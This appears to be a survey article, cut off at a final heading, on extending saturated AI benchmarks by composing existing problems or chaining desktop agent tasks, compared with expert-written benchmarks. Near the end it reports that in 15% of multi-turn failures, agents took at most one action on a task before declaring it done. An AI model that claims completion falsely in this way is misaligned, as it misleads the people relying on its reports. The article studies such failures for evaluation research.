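# Extending AI Benchmarks by Composing Existing Problems, Compared with Expert-Written Benchmarks

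## Why benchmarks run out and two ways to extend them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores also guide decisions about deployment and regulation. Most popular benchmarks have a short useful life, because models improve until the best all score near the maximum and the scores no longer show which is better. Benchmark makers can respond by paying experts to write harder problems or by joining existing problems into longer ones. Joining looks much cheaper, but it is less clear whether it gives an equally good test.

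A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a test problem and a rule for marking it. A very easy item might read "A bus has 12 rows of 4 seats. How many seats does it have?" The benchmark's makers store the answer, 48, as the answer key. Marking the item means comparing the model's reply with the key. Items without a single correct answer are marked using a test program or a list of written criteria.

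Models can answer the same problem differently each time, so testers often ask more than once. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, such as 0.7 for seven successes in ten attempts. The benchmark score is usually the average pass rate over all problems. For example, in one part of the test suite described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model attempts 66 command-line tasks three times each, and automatic tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

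### How a benchmark stops separating models

One example of the problem is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that experts could answer and most non-experts could not. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. In its final results table, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the top model scored 95.45% and the seventeenth scored 92.42%, a difference of six questions.

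Luck alone could produce a gap of that size. If a model scores s on n questions, the standard error of the score (roughly, the typical size of the luck in it) is about √(s(1 − s)/n). For the leader and the seventeenth model on 198 questions, the standard error of the difference comes to 2.4 points, so a cautious tester would want a gap of about 4.7 points before ruling out chance at the usual 95% level. By that rule none of the first 24 models in the table differs reliably from the leader. (The models all answer the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be somewhat sharper.)

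Improvements are harder to measure near the top of a benchmark because the room for improvement shrinks faster than the standard error. On 198 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points and leaves 50 points to gain. At 95%, the standard error is 1.5 points, but only 5 points remain.

Models solve the easiest items in a benchmark first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out. An item that every model solves adds the same amount to every score, so it costs money to run but doesn't help distinguish between models. Items this easy, or nearly so, have become common in tests that combine images and text. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 such benchmarks, and average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items.

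The true ceiling can also be below 100%, because some items are faulty. In the *MMGist* test, all 12 models failed 695 items, and manual checks found defects in 27.8% of those. Software benchmarks can be much worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because the tests rejected working solutions, which makes a score of 80% hard to interpret.

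Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and that they approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and it may still separate better models. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, then convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they count as high saturation.

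That figure depends partly on how the index counts items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison, but this makes every score look noisier. On the top five results in the Vals AI table, their formula gives 0.97 with the square root and 0.64 with the full 198 questions, so even GPQA Diamond would no longer count as highly saturated. Their ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changes with this choice, but using full item counts could lower the total of 29 and could not raise it. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are, so it can flag a benchmark on which they all do badly. Harder items therefore help only if they widen the gaps between models as well as lowering their scores.

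Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argues in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that even a test that models max out on the day of its release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. His example of a long-lived benchmark is GPQA, which dates from the end of 2023 and, by his estimate, took two years to saturate. But finding out which of this year's models is stronger requires a test on which their scores still differ.

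### Why the old recipe stopped working

For years, the makers of reasoning benchmarks followed roughly the same recipe. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes that recipe and declares it obsolete. The tasks had to be text-only, short enough for a human expert to finish within several hours, easy to grade, and done better by experts than by AI systems. By May 2026, when Epoch AI published the essay, tasks that met all four conditions were hard to find.

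Epoch AI proposes giving up at least one of them. A benchmark can use pictures. When Epoch staff photographed the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asked at which step of the manual each part was first used, the best models scored only around 40%. A benchmark can also use longer tasks, such as a run of card games or a very large software project. It can accept answers that only people can judge, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. Or it can include tasks that human experts don't know how to do.

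All of these take more time and money than the old method, but some take much more than others. Epoch AI thinks one person can still put together an interesting picture-based test in a week. Problems beyond human ability require much rarer expertise. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 significant unsolved problems, a selection few people could have made. A model has to settle each one with a proof that a computer can check. In the first results, from September 2026, the best of five models solved two of the 68, at a budget of $300 per problem.

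Other testers have made similar changes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated. It added a set of long office projects built by industry experts and a document-reading test with 1,275 expert-written marking criteria. The next month, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, with a refined version of 1,000 questions and removed saturated questions from a test of factual knowledge.

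### Writing new problems or joining old ones

In expert curation, qualified people write, solve and review test items. For GPQA, specialists wrote questions in their own fields and then tried questions from each other's fields, which showed whether, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist.

Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in expert-curated benchmarks than in others of comparable age, which is some evidence that expert curation helps. They are cautious about this result because the groups they compared differ a good deal in age. When they modelled all the factors together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The larger worry is that, as models improve, fewer people can write problems that are both hard and certain to have a right answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, for which research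 mathematicians reportedly needed months to produce a few hundred problems.

Composition avoids the search for new problems by joining two or more seed problems, which are existing problems with known answers, into a single item. Suppose a second seed problem is "48 people share a bill of 960 euros equally. How much does each pay?", with the answer 20. Joining it to the bus problem gives, "A bus has 12 rows of 4 seats. As many people as the bus has seats share a bill of 960 euros equally. How much does each pay?" The answer is still 20, but a model now has to calculate the 48 first.

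Even a simple link like this one can lower scores considerably. *R-HORIZON* (2025) linked competition problems so that each needed the answer to the one before, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer in it was. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025, scored 87.3% on single problems from a 2025 American mathematics contest and 24.6% on chains of five. Newer models have overtaken it, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. But they show that a test maker can bring a strong model's score well below the maximum without commissioning new questions.

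In Epoch AI's terms, composition gives up only the short time horizon. The items are still text with easily graded answers, so the method should avoid the higher costs. If models catch up, test makers can raise the difficulty by adding another part. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, says in the podcast that he has long wanted tasks like this, where the set-up stays the same and the difficulty can increase almost without limit. In his own attempt, MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs of increasing size, but many of the early tasks were saturated before release. Making tasks artificially long does not guarantee that a benchmark will last, either. Epoch AI notes that on GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of a great deal of data at once, the best score jumped from under 40% to 80% with one model, Claude Mythos.

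Composition is one of several cheap ways to make new benchmark items from existing material. Discussions of benchmarks easily confuse these methods, which differ most in where the answer key comes from.

| Method | Example | Where the answer key comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | The bus problem supplies the number of people who share the bill | The seed problems' stored answers, if the link leaves them unchanged |
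| Changing the numbers | "A bus has 13 rows of 4 seats" | A fresh calculation: 52 |
| Generating from a program | A program fills in "A bus has r rows of s seats" | The program, which computes r × s |
| Asking a language model | "Write a harder problem about bus seats and give its answer" | The language model, so somebody has to check it |

Changing the numbers guards against a model that has memorised "48", but the new problem is about as hard as the old one, so it does little to extend a saturated benchmark. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam uses a related idea, checking whether models answer simple questions consistently when the wording or details vary slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

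Program-generated problems can be as long as the tester likes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses one such generator, iGSM, which produces school-style word problems about invented quantities, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees. The generator has more than 90 trillion solution patterns and lets the tester set the number of operations a problem needs. However, program-generated problems cover a narrow range of subjects. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, the method works only where a formal specification exists. A program cannot use an arithmetic template to generate a good question about contract law, for example.

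Language models can write about any subject, including contract law. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) uses AI agents to plan a benchmark, write its items and then study a model's mistakes for ideas about the next batch. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) has language models rewrite existing items to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. Human experts still check each item before it enters the benchmark, so some of the cost of expert curation remains.

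*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a technique very similar to composition. It pools the options from several multiple-choice questions into one long list and asks the model to match each question with an option. The original answer keys still work. The paper contrasts this with methods that alter each question separately, such as asking a four-option question four times, shifting the options by one place each time, and requiring the right answer every time. Those methods make a question harder once, but offer no way to increase the difficulty again when models catch up.

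### The argument for composition

If composition is to replace expert curation, and not merely supplement it, four things have to be true:

1. The answers stay correct when a test maker joins the problems.
2. Composed items measure something that their seed problems do not.
3. Memorisation distorts scores on composed items no more than it distorts scores on newly written ones.
4. Composed items give more information per dollar than expert-written items do.

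*R-HORIZON* asserts part of this when it calls its method "scalable, controllable, and low-cost", but a low cost per item supports only half of the fourth premise and none of the first three. There are reasons to doubt all four. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* warns that attempts to make problems longer or more complex often add ambiguity faster than real difficulty, and an ambiguous item has no reliable answer key. Scores may also fall only because the chances of error add up. A model that solves each of five unrelated problems 95% of the time will solve all five only about 77% of the time, even though the combination tests no new ability. Seed problems are often old and public, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training. Finally, a low cost per item is an advantage only if the item helps tell models apart. The evidence for each premise follows in the order of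 the list, after the methods are explained.

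## How existing questions are joined into longer ones

Benchmark makers can join problems by concatenation, which puts independent problems in one prompt, or by chaining, which makes a later problem depend on the answer to an earlier one. Chaining methods differ most in whether the later problem keeps its original answer. If it doesn't, the old answer key no longer works and somebody has to find a new answer.

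### Several questions in one prompt

Researchers first put several questions in one prompt to reduce computation on simple tasks, such as sorting texts into categories. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to make old benchmarks hard again. It calls the number of questions in each prompt the stress level, s.

The construction takes the N questions of a benchmark in order. Prompt number i contains question i and the s − 1 questions that follow it, returning to the start of the list after the last question. With four questions and s = 3, the prompts contain questions 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-1 and 4-1-2, so every question appears once in each of the three positions. A model may do worse on whatever comes last, and the rotation spreads that disadvantage evenly across the questions. The number of prompts stays at N whatever the stress level s, but each reply has to answer more questions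 as s increases.

The prompt labels the questions Q1, Q2 and so on, then adds brief instructions for the model to answer them one by one and put each answer in its own box, or in its own code block if the answer is a program. A search program or a second language model then extracts the answers.

Pan and colleagues mark each answer separately, so a model that gets two of three questions right earns two-thirds of a point. The score is the average over all N × s answers. A model unaffected by the extra questions would score the same as on the ordinary benchmark.

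The maximum stress level, meaning the largest number of questions in one prompt, is lower for harder benchmarks. It is 12 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, nine for MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, and five for the hardest sets. The headline score averages the scores at all levels above one.

Since the questions themselves don't change, the method works with almost any seed problem whose answer can be marked on its own. Pan and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice science questions and programming problems as well as mathematics. One weakness is that each question only shares prompts with its neighbours in the benchmark's file, which at s = 5 are the four questions before it and the four after it. If the file is sorted by difficulty, hard questions will mostly appear with other hard questions. Shuffling the file several times and averaging the results would fix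 this.

Concatenation tests whether a model can deal with several problems at once, but not whether it can use one result to get the next, because it can skip question 2 and still answer question 3.

### Links that keep the old answers

*R-HORIZON* makes each problem depend on the one before it without touching the answer keys. This is answer-preserving chaining. The method hides a number in the later problem and tells the model how to recover it from the earlier answer:

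1. Keep only seed problems that have an integer as their answer and at least one integer in their text.
2. For each integer in the text, ask a language model whether the problem becomes unsolvable without it. Keep the problem if at least one integer passes this test.
3. Line up the chosen problems. In every problem after the first, replace one of the essential integers, m, with a placeholder, v.
4. Before that problem, add a line that defines v as the previous answer plus a fixed number. The fixed number is m − a, where a is the stored answer to the previous problem.

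A model that solved the previous problem correctly has its answer, a, so it calculates v = a + (m − a) = m. This puts the original number back into the next problem, so the stored answer is still correct and nobody has to solve the problem again. The same subtraction works for any two suitable problems in either order, and a test maker can repeat it to build a chain of any length.

The paper includes a chain of four competition problems. In the first, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The answer is the number of stack sizes up to 2024 for which Bob can force a win, which is 809.

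The second problem is about Aya, who walks nine kilometres every morning and stops at a coffee shop. At her usual speed the outing takes four hours, and at two kilometres an hour faster it takes two hours and 24 minutes. The solver must find how many minutes it takes at half a kilometre an hour above her usual speed. The chained prompt replaces the "four" with an unknown number, defined as the first answer minus 805. The first answer is 809, so the missing number is 4. The other two links work the same way.

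| Problem | Hidden number | How the model recovers it | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token game | None | | 809 |
| Aya's walk | 4, the hours at her usual speed | 809 − 805 | 204 |
| Smallest sphere that can hold any box of a given surface area and volume | 54, the surface area | 204 − 150 | 721 |
| A product built from ω, a number whose 13th power is 1 | 1, the value that ω must not take | 721 − 720 | 321 |

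A mistake early in the chain carries forward. If a model gets 810 for the token game, it will then use five hours as the length of Aya's usual outing. Even if it does everything else correctly, it will get about 235.7 minutes instead of the correct 204. Answers in this competition are always whole numbers, so a model that checks its answer could detect the earlier mistake from the fractional result.

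The last link in the chain is much weaker than the others. The trivial case of a number whose 13th power is 1 is 1 itself, so anyone who knows the subject would expect the problem to exclude it. A model can therefore fill in the 1 without solving the sphere problem. It can even work backwards to the third answer, which must be 721 if subtracting 720 gives 1. The filter in step 2 misses this because it checks whether the problem needs the number, not whether a solver can guess it.

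The filter also removes many seeds. *R-HORIZON* keeps 257 of the 500 problems in MATH500 and 18,015 (37%) of a collection of 48,371 training problems. It keeps 28 of 30 problems from each of two years of the AIME, the American competition that the four problems above come from, because AIME answers are always whole numbers. The filter removes problems whose answers are fractions or formulas, so the chained version of a benchmark probably overrepresents topics such as counting, where answers are usually whole numbers.

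The subtraction would work with any kind of number, but using integers hides the two numbers being subtracted. If the previous answer were √2 and the hidden number 5, the prompt would have to define v as the previous answer plus 5 − √2, which reveals both. With integers, the difference between 809 and 4 is written as 805, which reveals neither.

A few seed problems can be joined into a great many chains. The 257 problems from MATH500 allow 65,792 ordered pairs and more than four billion ordered chains of four. *R-HORIZON* builds 500 composed items from them, with up to 16 problems in each. If all 500 items had 16 problems, each seed would appear about 31 times on average. The new combinations contain only the mathematics of the original 257 problems.

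*R-HORIZON* also marks replies differently from REST. The model is told to give every answer in the chain, and one wrong answer fails the whole item. GPT-4.1 extracts the answers from each reply, because models follow the requested format less reliably as the chains get longer. For one small model on MATH500, a simple search for boxed answers agreed with GPT-4.1 97% of the time on chains of two problems and 91% of the time on chains of 16. With the simple search, formatting errors would have caused part of the measured drop in score.

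### Links that change the answer

Answer-changing chaining is the more obvious way to link two problems. It puts the first problem's answer straight into the second problem, which then has a new number in it and usually a new answer.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, built Compositional GSM, a set of 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the answer to the first problem is a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem describes 27 unicorns. A third of them are in the Scottish Highlands, and two-thirds of the Scottish ones are female. There are six female Scottish unicorns, and the prompt calls this number X. In the second problem, Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches. It is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore eight times as big as Peter's, or 48 cubic inches.

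The stored answer to the locker problem doesn't apply here, because it was calculated for a different value of X. Hosseini and colleagues had solutions to the GSM8K problems written as short programs, so they got the new answer by replacing one number in the code and running it again. For the locker problem, the code only has to multiply Peter's volume by four and then by two.

Some pairs of problems can't be joined, because putting a new number into the second problem can easily lead to a negative number of apples or 3.7 children. Hosseini and colleagues therefore chose the first problem, and the number to replace in the second, so that the new answer would be a positive integer, different from the old answer but not too far from it. Otherwise, models might do worse simply because the composed problems involved much bigger numbers than those in GSM8K. The new questions also needed a separate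 check, because a calculation can still work when the story no longer makes sense.

The altered second problems also have to be tested on their own. To find out whether the link makes a problem harder, a tester has to know how well the model does on the locker problem with the number 6 written in it, and the original GSM8K score doesn't measure that. Hosseini and colleagues therefore ran the 1,200 altered problems separately. Answer-preserving chains don't need this extra test, because each part is the same as its seed once the model has recovered the hidden number.

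Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built long problems mainly to train models, but their method works equally well for testing. They join each problem to the next with an adapter, a small rule that turns the first problem's answer into the second's input. If problem j turns input x_j into answer y_j, and φ_j is the adapter, the next input is x_(j+1) = φ_j(y_j). The adapter can pass the answer on unchanged, rescale it or convert its units.

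Their example has three steps:

- Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to $10.
- Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times Weng's earnings, or $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. She still needs $5.
- James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the number of pages in each letter equals the number of dollars Betty needs. At five pages a letter, he writes 1,040 pages a year.

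The adapter between Weng and Betty multiplies by ten, which turns a small wage into a believable price for a wallet. The adapter between Betty and James only changes dollars to pages. The wallet happens to cost $100 in the original GSM8K problem too, so Betty's answer stays the same. James's letters are three pages long in the original, and making them longer raises his answer from 624 pages to 1,040. Motwani and colleagues also check that units and types of answer match, keep numbers within a sensible range and remove duplicates. Unlike *R-HORIZON*, they mark only the final answer.

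Motwani and colleagues use both kinds of chaining. They use answer-changing chaining, which they call "substitution," for GSM8K, and answer-preserving chaining, which they call "transformation," for problems from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 is drawn. Transformation links integer answers by addition or subtraction, much as *R-HORIZON* does.

The answer-preserving method would suit harder mathematics better. A school word problem can usually still be solved if its numbers change, but competition setters choose numbers that give a neat answer. In the sphere problem above, the solver must write the squared radius as a fraction p/q and then give p + q. If the surface area of the boxes were 55 instead of 54, the squared radius would be irrational and the question would have no answer.

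Motwani and colleagues expect that subjects such as physics, chemistry and computer science will need substitution for the links to be meaningful. That seems right, because "the first answer minus 805" is an odd way to specify the length of a walk, whereas a physics problem could naturally calculate a speed and then use it to find a braking distance. But the test maker would need a reliable way to recalculate the distance for each new speed.

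### One pair joined both ways

The bus problem from earlier (12 rows of 4 seats, answer 48) can show the difference. The other seed could be "A baker packs 60 rolls into bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?", with the answer 10.

| | Answer-preserving | Answer-changing |
|---|---|---|
| Second problem after joining | "A baker has 12 more rolls than the bus has seats. She packs them into bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?" | "A baker has as many rolls as the bus has seats. She packs them into bags of 6. How many bags does she fill?" |
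| Number of rolls | 48 + 12 = 60 | 48 |
| Answer | 10, as before | 8, which is new |
| Work for the test maker | Subtract 48 from 60 | Solve the bakery problem again |

If the bus had 50 seats, the answer-preserving version would only need "12 more rolls" changed to "10 more rolls". The answer-changing version would give eight and a third bags, so the test maker would have to add an adapter or use a different bus problem. But a model that has memorized the bakery problem from its training data could answer 10 without counting any seats, and that final answer would be marked correct in the answer-preserving version but not in the answer-changing one.

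Sometimes the two methods coincide. The bill-splitting problem already involved 48 people, and the answer to the bus problem was also 48, so that answer could be inserted without changing the answer to the second problem. Such matches are rare among numbers, but a method that links questions through names has to rely on them.

### Linking questions by name, and branching

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins factual questions about Wikipedia passages. For example, the seeds "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The combined question has the same answer as the second seed, so this is answer-preserving chaining with a name in place of a number.

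A name such as Sam Nujoma can't be adjusted by arithmetic to fit another question, as a number can, so the answer to one question has to appear unchanged in the text of the other. Trivedi and colleagues therefore needed a very large pool of seed questions, which they drew from five existing datasets. They looked for pairs in which the first answer is a named person, place or thing that the second question mentions, the second answer does not appear in the first question, and the two questions come with different passages.

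The same name can also refer to different things, as "Georgia" does. Each pair of questions therefore had to pass three automatic checks that the name referred to the same thing in both: a program that labels types of name, a Wikipedia search, and a model that matches names to Wikipedia articles. Paid workers then rechecked each linked name and rejected about 8% of the combinations. They also wrote the final wording, since pasting one question into another tends to produce clumsy English.

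Many pairs of questions that seem to fit together are still poor test items, because a model can answer the second question without the first. Trivedi and colleagues blanked out the linking name and dropped second questions that a trained model could still answer, which left only 26.5% of them. They also dropped first questions that a model could answer without reading the passage, which left 74.5%. The finished set has 24,814 composed questions made from 21,020 simple ones. Each comes with 20 paragraphs of text, most of them distractors.

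The simple questions in a longer one can form a branching structure as well as a single line. One question in the set is, in effect, "When did the company that 'McDonaldization' is named after open its first branch in the country where Horndean lies?" A model has to work out that the company is McDonald's and that Horndean is in England, in either order, before it can look for the date, 1974. If each simple question is drawn as a dot and each dependence as an arrow, two arrows meet at the last dot. Mathematicians call such a drawing a directed acyclic graph, where "acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its start. A loop would make the longer question impossible to solve step by step, because the answers in the loop would depend on each other. Trivedi and colleagues use six graph shapes, each with two to four simple questions.

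Recent benchmarks use bigger graphs. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) joins between two and 13 subproblems from different fields, including coding, mathematics, data analysis and web search, and lets models use any tools they have. The best model at release, GPT-5.5, scored 43.3%. However, many items also have encoded prompts and deliberate padding, so joining is not the only thing that makes them hard.

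For its own web-search items, *R-HORIZON* instead starts with long questions that already involve several unknown facts. It has a language model find each unknown's value on the relevant web pages, then arranges the unknowns in a graph. Cutting the graph at different points gives versions of the same question with one to five unknowns. The benchmark uses 50 questions, each in five versions. This method avoids artificial links, but it requires long questions that someone has already written.

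### Why programs are harder to chain

*R-HORIZON* concatenates its 279 coding problems without linking them. The answer to a mathematics problem is a number that the next problem can use directly, but the answer to a coding problem is a program. Many different programs may be correct, so there is no single value to pass to the next problem. A test maker could ask for the program's output on a particular input and pass that on, but finding the output requires running the code, which a model writing a single reply may not be able to do.

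*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by passing on the program itself. Each item pairs a base problem from an existing benchmark with a harder one whose solution should call the base solution. For instance, the base problem might ask for a function that tests whether a number is prime, and the harder one for a function that adds up all the primes in a list. It doesn't matter how the model wrote the first function, as long as the second can use it.

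The harder problem is new, however. Yu and colleagues gave the base problem to a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which wrote the harder problem, a candidate solution and some test inputs. They ran the solution on the inputs and turned the outputs into automatic tests, and people corrected faulty solutions along the way. Each item therefore starts from only one existing problem, and the method lies somewhere between composition and asking a language model for new problems. To join two existing coding problems in this way, a test maker would have to search a large pool for pairs in which the solution to one is useful in the other, as Trivedi and colleagues did with names.

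Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure on BigCodeBench, a set of more practical programming tasks, to show that it works elsewhere. As seeds, they used 57 tasks that had been solved in 50% to 70% of earlier attempts. Any of the methods can be used with seeds chosen by difficulty. No model has a realistic chance of solving a long chain if the seeds are too hard, and if every model can solve the seeds, the chain only distinguishes models by how well they handle the joining.

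### What each method needs from its seeds

Benchmark makers therefore have to check what kind of answers their existing problems have before choosing a method. Multiple-choice biology questions can go directly into a REST prompt, but they have no numerical answer to pass on to the next question.

| Method | How the parts connect | What the seeds need | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST, by Pan and colleagues | Same prompt, no link | Answers that can be marked separately | Nothing |
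| *R-HORIZON*, mathematics | Hidden number, old answer kept | An integer answer and an essential integer in the text | 243 of 500 problems in MATH500; 2 of 30 in each AIME set |
| Compositional GSM, by Hosseini and colleagues | First answer inserted, new answer calculated | A numerical answer, and a solution in code for the second problem | Pairs whose new answer is not a positive integer near the old one |
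| h1, by Motwani and colleagues | Adapter between problems, answer recalculated for GSM8K and kept for MATH | Numerical answers, and a way to recalculate them where they change | Mismatched units or types, numbers out of range, duplicates |
| MuSiQue, by Trivedi and colleagues | Shared name, old answer kept | An answer that another question mentions by name | Pairs without a shared name; then 73.5% of second questions and 25.5% of first questions |
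| HumanEval Pro, by Yu and colleagues | New program calls the old one | A function that a harder problem can build on | Nothing for lack of a partner, since a language model writes the second problem to fit |

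## Joining tasks for agents that work on a computer

An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many steps, can change the files and programs that its next task depends on, whereas answering one written question doesn't alter the next. A test maker who joins agent tasks must therefore ensure that the computer is in the right state at the start of each task and that the marking still works at the end.

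A program called an evaluator usually takes the place of an answer key. It checks whether the agent's work has reached the required result, for instance by opening a spreadsheet and comparing its cells with stored values.

OSWorld is a well-known set of 369 short desktop tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the set called OSWorld-Verified. High scores like this are why test makers want longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* introduces 108 new, much longer tasks, while *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins the old ones.

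### Why desktop tasks do not simply follow one another

Some tasks can be joined in only one order. Suppose one task is to delete every picture in the Downloads folder, and another is to put beach.jpg from that folder on a slide. An agent can make the slide and then delete the pictures, but if it deletes the pictures first, it can't make the slide.

Tasks may also need different starting states. Each OSWorld task begins from a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole machine with certain programs and settings in place. The test software loads the snapshot, runs set-up actions such as opening a file, and gives the agent its instructions. If the second task in a chain needs a different snapshot, loading it erases everything the agent did in the first task.

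Instructions that are clear on their own can become ambiguous when tasks are chained. For example, "Make the title of the open document bold" could refer to either of two documents if an earlier task left a second one open.

Evaluators can fail in similar ways. An evaluator that compares a whole spreadsheet with a stored copy will mark later work wrong if the agent correctly added a column for an earlier task. A later task can also remove the result of an earlier one before the evaluator runs. Suppose the first task is to save budget.xlsx on the desktop and the second is to move everything on the desktop into an archive folder. An agent that does both correctly will fail the first task if that task's evaluator looks for the file on the desktop at the end.

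### Finding tasks that fit

Siu and colleagues left out eight OSWorld tasks that need Google Drive and compiled a profile of each of the other 361. A program extracted most of each profile from the task's files: its snapshot, its set-up actions, which files it writes, what it destroys and what its evaluator reads. Claude Opus 4.7 then added details that are harder to extract, such as which files must already exist, which services the user must be logged in to and the user's goal.

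The next step is to score ordered pairs of tasks. The score for A followed by B estimates whether, after task A, an agent can still do task B and the evaluator can still mark it. Some problems rule a pair out, such as different snapshots or a first task that shuts down a program the second one needs. Others only lower the score, such as a risk that the first task will overwrite a file the second one uses. A pair scores higher if both tasks use the same application or if the first produces a file the second needs.

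The snapshot rule is the most restrictive, removing about 87% of all ordered pairs on its own, based on the number of tasks that start from each snapshot. The number links in *R-HORIZON* have no such restriction.

The remaining pairs form a directional compatibility graph, in which an arrow from task A to task B means that B can follow A. Siu and colleagues used beam search to build chains along the arrows, repeatedly extending the most promising partial chains by one task and dropping the rest. They searched for chains of two, three or four tasks involving one, two or three applications, which makes nine combinations of chain length and number of applications.

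The search produced 5,296 candidates, and the program removed 589 of them as duplicates. Siu and colleagues chose 389 of the rest, favouring combinations, applications and snapshots that they had too few of, and sent them to a language-model judge, again Claude Opus 4.7. The judge checked whether one person could plausibly have asked for all the tasks in a chain, and rejected nine of the 389.

Siu and colleagues take the low rejection rate as a sign that the earlier steps had already removed most bad chains. But the judge's instructions were lenient. Because people often switch between unrelated jobs, a chain failed only if something in it contradicted the idea of a single user. The judge also rated how natural each chain seemed from 1 to 5. The accepted chains averaged 3.4, while 370 long desktop prompts written by people averaged 4.5. No human raters checked these scores, which Siu and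 colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The last step checks each chain as a whole, because a chain can fail even if every neighbouring pair of tasks fits together. For example, the third task might need a file that the first one deleted. If a chain fails, the program removes the last task and tries again. Of the 347 chains in the final set, 148 passed only after being shortened this way.

Those chains contain 1,056 tasks but draw on only 189 of the 361 seeds, so each of those seeds appears between five and six times on average. Some kinds of task combine much more easily than others. The 31 tasks that start from a general operating-system snapshot led to 67 chains, while the 72 that start from the Chrome browser snapshot led to only 27. The composed benchmark therefore covers a different mix of desktop work from OSWorld.

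### One prompt or several

Siu and colleagues tested each chain in two ways. In the single-turn version, the agent gets all the instructions at once, in order, and every evaluator runs at the end. In the multi-turn version, the agent gets one task at a time, and an evaluator grades each task before the next begins. The computer keeps its state between tasks. Both versions allow 75 steps per task, but the agent can use leftover steps from one task on another only in the single-turn version.

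They ran four models and used all-or-nothing scoring for the chains, so an agent had to succeed at every task to complete one.

| Model | Chains completed, single-turn | Chains completed, multi-turn | Tasks completed, single-turn | Tasks completed, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
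| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

Three of the four models completed more chains when they got the tasks one at a time, over multiple turns. Part of the gain may come from how the tasks are marked. An agent that saves budget.xlsx on the desktop keeps its mark in the multi-turn version even if a later task moves the file, but loses the mark in the single-turn version.

The results also leave it unclear how much harder the chains are than their seeds. The 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a newer model and a different selection of tasks, and Siu and colleagues didn't run the 189 seeds separately for comparison. They ran each model only once on each version of a chain, so the finer results are unreliable. In the single-turn version, for example, GPT 5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains, a pattern that Siu and colleagues treat as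 only suggestive.

Another limitation is that Claude Opus 4.7 helped build the benchmark and was then tested on it. GPT 5.5 still scored higher on both versions, so any advantage wasn't enough to put Claude ahead, but Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

Language models labeled the main cause of failure in 320 failed runs, 40 for each combination of model and version. In 60% of cases, the agent had produced the right kind of file or output but got a detail wrong. In 15% of failures in the multi-turn version, the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. Set-up or software faults caused only 3% of all the failures.

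The true share of failures caused by faulty joins could be higher than the 3% that Siu and colleagues see as evidence that the chains work. That figure does suggest that few chains crash or fail to open their files. But if an earlier task changes something that a later evaluator checks, correct work can look like a file with one wrong detail, and would probably be labelled as part of the 60%.

### Agents that inherit their own code

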